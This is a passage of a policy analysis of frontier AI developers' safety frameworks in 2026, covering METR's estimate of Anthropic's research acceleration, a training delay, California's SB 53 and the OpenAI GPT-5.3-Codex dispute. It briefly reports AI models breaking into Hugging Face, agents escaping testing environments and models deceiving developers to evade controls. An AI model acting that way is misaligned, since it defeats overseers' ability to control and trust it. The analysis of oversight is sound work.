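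Nobody can measure the pace of AI research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. An estimate this close would presumably have required a response under the 2025 burden of proof, but the 2026 policy allowed Anthropic to report that it was below the threshold and continue.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on November 5, the same day as its review. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 for the study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its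 models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, but Brinsa reports that it learned when each had become available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can speed up research inside the company long before its public release, or even if it is never released.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

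| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the later increase, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

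METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors besides AI had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but by October 2026 it guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That could still satisfy the policy, which requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

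One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster still has to wait for them to run, and most of them may not produce useful results.

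Another question under the policy is whether the trend is likely to produce more acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and research also requires deciding which questions are worth asking.

### The missing evidence

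METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. METR said the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked.

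Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

This concern is reasonable, because if Anthropic has found a better way to use AI in research, publishing it could speed up the race. But the thresholds were meant partly to produce evidence that would persuade governments and rivals to act, and much of the best evidence in this case was too useful to rivals to publish. Rivals learned that Anthropic was probably moving twice as fast, which may make them hurry, but they didn't learn enough to judge whether the danger justified slowing down.

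### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra calculated that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup in the researchers' own work.

Algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because computing power also contributes to it. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast, allowing for some uncertainty about AI's share, and the policy's own example gives three times.

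Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. After several months at the new pace, the necessary speedup might be about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff estimated, although both numbers are rough.

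If better models speed up research more, the effect could compound. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a similar conclusion but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Computing power could be one such bottleneck. In the model, if labour and computing power matter equally, each further doubling of algorithmic progress takes four times as much work unless the developer also has more computing power for experiments.

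### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks and had to describe the risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage.

| Date | Recognising an acceleration | The threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened | None of its current models had been designated as exceeding it |
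| November 2 | It had already failed to identify one in time | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10 | The same admission | It had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic attributed its finding to "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than to observations of its current models. The company was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. It did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

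The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. This assessment is compatible with the prospectus, which concerns the company's progress as a whole rather than one model.

A good argument for relying on expectations is that benchmarks show an acceleration only after researchers have built the models that cause it, so waiting for benchmark results could mean applying safeguards too late. But a finding based on forecasts is harder to check. Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts that METR had seen, so outsiders have the conclusion without the evidence they need to judge it.

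Anthropic announced the finding in its prospectus, and by November 12 Zinner had found no separate statement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be precise in that document, which its voluntary policy did not give it.

The October filing also shows how much Anthropic stood to gain from crossing the threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. A developer normally has a commercial reason to avoid a dangerous ability only if the safeguards cost more than the ability is worth, and Anthropic's plan for winning depended on this ability.

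### What the finding triggers

The finding added little to what Anthropic had planned to do at this threshold. Its security projects, monitoring and tests for misalignment were already under way, and it had met its goal on jailbreaks in October.

The stronger provisions depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. This definition suits the replacement route, because a particular model either can or cannot do the researchers' work, but it fits acceleration badly, because progress can double through several models, better tools and new working methods without any one model crossing the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the threshold was "intended to reflect" its definition of highly capable models, but it has now met the threshold without naming such a model.

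Compulsory outside review may therefore not apply yet, because it is required only when a Risk Report covers such a model. A separate rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. That rule also depends on an assessment of a particular model.

METR had already reviewed the automated research section, although Anthropic did not have to allow it. Even a compulsory review would probably not have made the missing forecasts public, because reviewers are not allowed to publish confidential information.

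The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead comes closer to applying. It applies if the company has a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one, so an expected model could be enough if it is near and is itself past the threshold. But Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Amodei describes a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement on November 17. Google is less clearly a near competitor on this measure, since FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for AI research as not reached. Together, these reports fall well short of clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon.

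Anthropic could thus meet its most important threshold without having to stop anything. It updated its policy page on December 2 but left version 3.4 in force, including the definition that creates this uncertainty. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027 and must discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

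### The training delay

On November 30, Amodei announced two forms of restraint in an essay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one.

Amodei said the company wanted higher standards of alignment and weight security before training the next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects.

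This looks a lot like an if-then commitment, since it requires better safeguards before the next training run. But Anthropic chose the standard after reaching the point where it would apply, as OpenAI had done with Astra. A rival could not have planned around the delay, and the announcement gives outsiders no test for deciding whether training should start in January.

Anthropic bears most of the loss from the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, so six weeks would be worth about twelve at the old rate. But the loss is probably smaller than that, because the company can continue other research and improve its existing models while it waits. It can also keep selling those models, since the delay affects only an unreleased generation.

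If AI makes each researcher much more productive, moving 100 of them from capabilities work to safety gives up more capabilities progress than it would have a year earlier. It also gives the safety teams more help, which a delay alone would not.

Investors did not appear alarmed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the essay. The rise suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do lasting damage to the company, though one morning's price is weak evidence, and they may have liked the proposed laws more than the delay.

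### The 14-day wait

The waiting period is Anthropic's own version of a "speed limit" that Amodei wants in law. The legal limit would apply to all developers and last 60 to 90 days, roughly five times as long as Anthropic's waiting period.

How much the limit slows research depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the current model lets researchers work at 1.8 times their old pace and the new one would raise this to 2 times. During a 14-day wait, they would do as much as they could in 12.6 days with the new model, a loss of 1.4 days. During a 90-day wait, they would lose 9 days. If the new model would instead double their current pace, they would lose 7 days in the shorter wait and 45 in the longer one. The limit therefore slows research only slightly while AI improves gradually, but much more when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is when a limit is most needed.

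A wait also limits how often self-improvement can repeat. If developers had to wait 14 days before using each model to help build its successor, there could be at most about 26 generations in a year, even if building each one took no time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Anthropic's current limit would therefore do little to prevent an extremely fast sequence of improvements, though it would give staff two weeks to test each model before relying on it.

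The limit also creates a temptation to cheat. The more valuable a new model is for research, the more a developer gains by using it early, and outsiders cannot detect early use without access to the company's systems. Embedded evaluators could help enforce the limit if they can find out when researchers start using each model.

### Whether rivals matched Anthropic

The clearest case of one developer matching another's commitment concerns independent evaluators. In September, Amodei (2026) called on companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Altman as replying that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same". OpenAI followed in November with its four assessors. Amodei also says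 that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry.

This is a small success for the "race to the top". Evaluators are fairly cheap, and both companies kept some control over what the evaluators could publish. Evaluators may also make larger commitments possible, because a developer that can see a rival's restraint has a better reason to restrain itself.

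The measures that slow a developer's own work have had less effect on rivals so far. By early December, no rival appeared to have announced a matching delay in pretraining or a wait before using new models in research. A few days is too short to judge how rivals will respond, and OpenAI had already paused some work twice that year. But Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down at different times and for different reasons. Neither had made its restraint depend on the other's, so a rival that carried on faced no response.

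Expressions of support are easier to obtain because stating an opinion doesn't require giving anything up. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) records that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the September essay, while Hassabis was more cautious and the White House objected.

### Proposals to bind everyone

Amodei's November essay outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit, and a general rule on the pace of development. According to Ortutay, testing would be mandatory, and government agencies or organisations they license would carry it out. Under the pacing rule, a developer could not train or release a model past certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match.

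This is the original promise of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but enforced by the government. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February because it might have been the only company keeping it. A law would remove that objection for companies under the same government, since each would know the others had to stop too. It would also shift much of the burden from the most careful company to those that had done less to prepare.

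OpenAI has also called for industry-wide limits. These would apply to its competitors too, which would reduce the disadvantage it complained of after halting its own work.

Common limits would need a measure that works for every company. One candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is simple to calculate and developers already use it, so it might avoid disputes over words such as "significantly".

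But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while building a more dangerous system.

A better measure will be hard to find. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A common limit would have to withstand arguments over much smaller differences, with large amounts of money at stake.

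### Too little, or in the company's interest

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but thought the plan far too weak. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not lead China by many years, so this would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

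Amodei's disagreement with Lifland about a pause depends largely on how hard alignment is. A modest slowdown among American companies might be enough if one or two more years of work could solve it, but six weeks will make almost no difference if it needs a decade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

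The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has asked for more since 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Anthropic's delay is about a quarter as long and applies only to Anthropic.

Others doubt Amodei's motive for proposing a slowdown. In September, Goertzel, a longtime researcher on artificial general intelligence, called the proposal "precalculatedly abortive", implying that Amodei expected it to fail. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial pressure could make AI more dangerous, but thought the same pressure was affecting Anthropic. Karpf wrote that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

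The training delay weakens part of this criticism, because Anthropic gave up time in a race that it describes as extremely close. In October, Mowshowitz had interpreted the share-offering documents to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, so the delay went further than investors had reason to expect. But the delay was also short enough to be consistent with self-interest. Better security protects the company's most valuable property, and a reputation for care helps it recruit. A law based on practices that Anthropic already follows would be a greater burden on its rivals.

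These benefits make the delay weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do when the commercial and safety arguments conflict, though they do not make the measures insincere or the safeguards less effective. Karpf's other objection is harder to answer with voluntary measures. Amodei had compared independent evaluators to bank regulators, but bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them.

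## Laws that make developers follow their own frameworks

Since January 1, 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. The fine is part of the penalty c in the earlier game, and it doesn't depend on customers or staff punishing the breach. But each company still decides what to promise in its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written separate documents to comply with the law, alongside their better-known policies.

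### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics had objected to the new liability it would have created for harm caused by AI and to its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as lighter and more flexible, with requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

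California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, but developers can use it to tell in advance whether the law will cover a planned model.

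A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

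The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The act does not specify the thresholds or safeguards. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

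Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The act makes it harder to rewrite a rule secretly, but a developer can still rewrite one to avoid breaking it. The wording apparently allows a company to weaken a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the change and its justification up to a month later.

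For each new model, developers must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents in the definition involve actual harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. No injuries were reported when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the company's duty to report the incident probably depended on this exception. A very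 serious warning could fall outside the definition because nobody was hurt.

The act also protects employees whose work involves these risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send them monthly updates on its investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

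### How much a breach would cost

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The original maximum was $10 million. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the reduction among several amendments that weakened the bill. Others removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and excused misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

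The fine is small compared with the value of releasing a model early. In the spring of 2026, Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* put Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, every 26 minutes. If skipping a required safeguard let it release a model one week earlier, and this raised its revenue for the week by 1 percent, the early release would bring in about $3.8 million, nearly four times the maximum fine. If the company thought it had a one in four chance of being fined, its expected fine would be at most $250,000.

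Revenue is not profit, and a developer could commit several violations at once, though the act does not explain how to count them. A lawsuit could also do more damage than the fine, because a court's finding that a company broke its safety rules would be harder to dismiss than a critic's accusation. The act may therefore matter most because it can publicly establish that a breach occurred, which would help customers, staff and investors impose their own penalties.

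Someone has to discover a breach before the law can be enforced. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

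The argument was about one row of a table in OpenAI's framework. For models that reach High capability in cybersecurity, the requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the neighbouring column describes the danger as a model that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

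OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI's reading is possible, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out the ambiguity in April 2025. But the reading is less natural given another part of the framework, which lists a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any field. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to models with that autonomy, it would add little. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous.

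OpenAI also treated the two abilities differently. It designated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For long-range autonomy, it relied on the fact that the model had not demonstrated the ability, though it acknowledged having no robust test for this. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not show that the exception applied, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

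The evidence in the system card was mixed. In simulated attacks, the model showed "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one outside test, and Apollo Research found that it rarely acted deceptively.

If the safeguards were required, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had them. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the report its framework requires on such risks.

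The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. California sued OpenAI in November over agents that had escaped their testing environments. The Midas Project's complaint had apparently led to no public ruling or fine by early December.

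The dispute shows that a legal duty is useful even without a penalty, because OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public. But it also shows how a vague rule protects the company that wrote it. OpenAI explained its narrower reading only in a note on the day of release, too late for anyone to object before the model went on sale.

### Separate documents for the law

On December 19, 2025, before the act took effect, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses the law's requirements and is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary.

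In its current policy, Anthropic gives two reasons for the separation. It wants to keep that policy focused on the most important measures, and it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as threats to human existence, which are far larger than the incidents the California act covers. These are sensible reasons for having two documents, but Anthropic could still have included its main promises in both. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, says the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

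When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, it publicly withdrew its promise to pause, which was in its voluntary policy, not the compliance framework. The promise would probably not have survived even if the voluntary policy had been the legal framework, because the act would have allowed Anthropic to remove it and publish a justification, much as it did.

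OpenAI followed on May 28 with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it designates as its framework under the California act. The document is also the public summary of its framework under the European Union's Code of Practice. The table compares it with the older Preparedness Framework.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
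| Fields with levels of risk | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control |
| Automates cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High: security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Tier 2: "appropriate" safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable |
| Attacks many well-defended critical systems without human help | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: the same general rule, with no explicit halt |
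| Rivals with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements under the competitor clause | No competitor clause |

The legal document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger, including harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has not yet set levels. But its safeguards are less specific, and the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards at High does not appear under Tier 2. If OpenAI released a model like GPT-5.3-Codex under the new document, the state would have to show that OpenAI had accepted too much risk, and OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable. A document this flexible may not need the competitor clause.

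### Which promises the state can enforce

California can fine a company for failing to publish a framework, report an incident or follow the framework it has designated for complying with the law. It probably cannot fine OpenAI merely for continuing to develop a Critical model, or Anthropic for weakening its ASL-3 protections, because those promises are in documents the companies have not designated.

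One could argue that it can, because the act defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which also describes the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also states in its legal document that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices". But OpenAI has clearly identified which document it intends to satisfy the law, and the argument appears to be untested.

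The ban on misleading statements is broader, covering any materially false statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, including claims in a voluntary policy. If Anthropic reported that its classifiers were running when they were not, it could break the law even though the act does not require it to have classifiers. A sincere promise that the company later changes is different because it was not false when the company made it. The act is therefore better at enforcing honesty about present safeguards than at enforcing promises about the future, which include all the promises to pause.

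### Whether enforcement leads to weaker promises

A legal penalty for breaking a promise makes the promise more credible, but it can also discourage developers from making precise promises. Suppose a developer gains 1 from making a precise promise instead of a vague one, perhaps because it attracts staff. It expects a one in four chance that it will later break the promise and lose 3 in reputation. The expected loss is 0.75, so it makes the precise promise. If a law adds a penalty of 2, the expected loss rises to 1.25, and the developer chooses the vague version, even though it would probably have kept the precise one.

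California's fine alone is too small to have this effect. An investigation and an adverse ruling could cost more, and a company's lawyers have little reason to risk that for a promise the law does not require. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much these concerns influenced the legal documents.

Minimum content rules would limit the incentive to promise less, because a vague document would itself break the law. They would also apply to careless developers, so a precise promise would no longer put a careful company at a disadvantage. Gallagher compares the present system with financial reporting in the United States, where companies do not choose the rules that their auditors apply. An independent board writes the accounting standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

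Dean Ball, a policy researcher who now works at OpenAI, has argued that it may be a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't prescribe standards, because AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Anthropic dropped its fixed testing margin after about a year, which supports part of this argument. A law could set the acceptable level of risk and let developers choose the methods, but legislators would still have to agree on that level.

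### Europe's stronger minimum

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than California's law on what a framework must contain. Signing the code is voluntary, and is a way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), requires signatories to set "clear and measurable thresholds" for how much of each systemic risk they will accept, and to explain how these thresholds guide their decisions.

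The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes the matching rules on safeguards. Signatories must have appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life, so that the remaining risk is acceptable, and must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. METR (2025) based its template framework mainly on the chapter. The template also covers how well the safeguards work and when the developer expects its models to reach higher tiers.

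The Code is therefore stricter about the form of a commitment, but each company still proposes its own level of acceptable risk. OpenAI's tiers, for example, describe "substantial" or "meaningful" help to attackers without giving a probability of harm, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as measurable. Under the Code, OpenAI has agreed to consider every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It will also write a plan to correct the problem if it finds that it has not followed the Code.

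The AI Act's penalties can be much larger than California's. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. That could easily exceed the gain from releasing a model a week early. But enforcement began only in August 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a website for compliance staff, and there appears to have been no public case against a leading developer since. Until the regulator brings one, companies can only guess how strictly it will interpret words such as "acceptable".

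### Other states, and the work of checking

Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI proposed in June to write these state measures into federal law. OpenAI may support them because it wants its rivals to face the same rules, or because it expects the rules to be a small burden.

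A report from the Carnegie Endowment in November examines how California should carry out its act. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. They see the act as a first step that gathers evidence for later policy. On this view, vague frameworks are less of a problem if they reveal enough for lawmakers to write better rules.

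But California has yet to set up much of the system for checking compliance. Ziosi and colleagues write that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision could affect companies' incentive to promise less, since they would have less room to be vague if the state accepted only detailed frameworks. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries of incidents without company names, so the public will learn about general patterns more easily than about any one developer's conduct.

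Ziosi and colleagues also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. On the day their report appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research, but its promises about that threshold are in its voluntary policy.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Consumer protection law could penalize developers for misleading safety claims, even those made only in a voluntary document. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI. The demands reportedly covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

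The FTC's inquiry does not establish that either company misled anyone, and the agency may take no action. If it did bring a case over safety claims, keeping legal and voluntary documents separate might protect the companies less, because either kind can mislead a customer. A company could respond by making its claims more accurate or by making fewer of them. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, so the companies may already have a reason to be careful about what they claim.

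## Which developers have such frameworks and how well they keep them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks by May 2024, well before any law required one. At an international summit in Seoul that month, many other developers promised to do the same.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the first day of a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI among the signatories, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also lists Meta and xAI. Four more developers, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the latest additions to February 2025.

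The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes the commitments' main terms. Each company would publish a framework that defined when a severe risk became intolerable without adequate safeguards. If no safeguards could keep a model below that threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. The promise makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, so it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's competitor clause or with Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause. Both could reply that the commitments let them consider "other relevant risk factors" when setting thresholds, and that the risk from rivals is one of these.

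Tech Monitor reported that the companies had no common definition of the thresholds and were due to define their own before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government also announced that 27 countries would work on shared thresholds, but two years later the companies were still setting their own.

### Who published a framework

METR found three frameworks to study in August 2024. By March 2025, the month after the French summit, it had found nine more, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI (METR, 2025).

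The total was still twelve that December. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. So eight of the twenty signatories had not clearly kept their promise to publish a framework, which is the easiest part of the commitments to check.

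As of June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no public framework. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for failing to publish.

### Eight frameworks compared

The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA come from METR's December 2025 survey. The others describe the versions current in the second half of 2026.

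| Developer | Risks covered | Type of threshold | Required safeguards | What stops without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Descriptions of ability | ASL-3 for known weapons, mostly goals and reports for the rest | Development or release, in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Two levels of ability | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Release at High, development at Critical |
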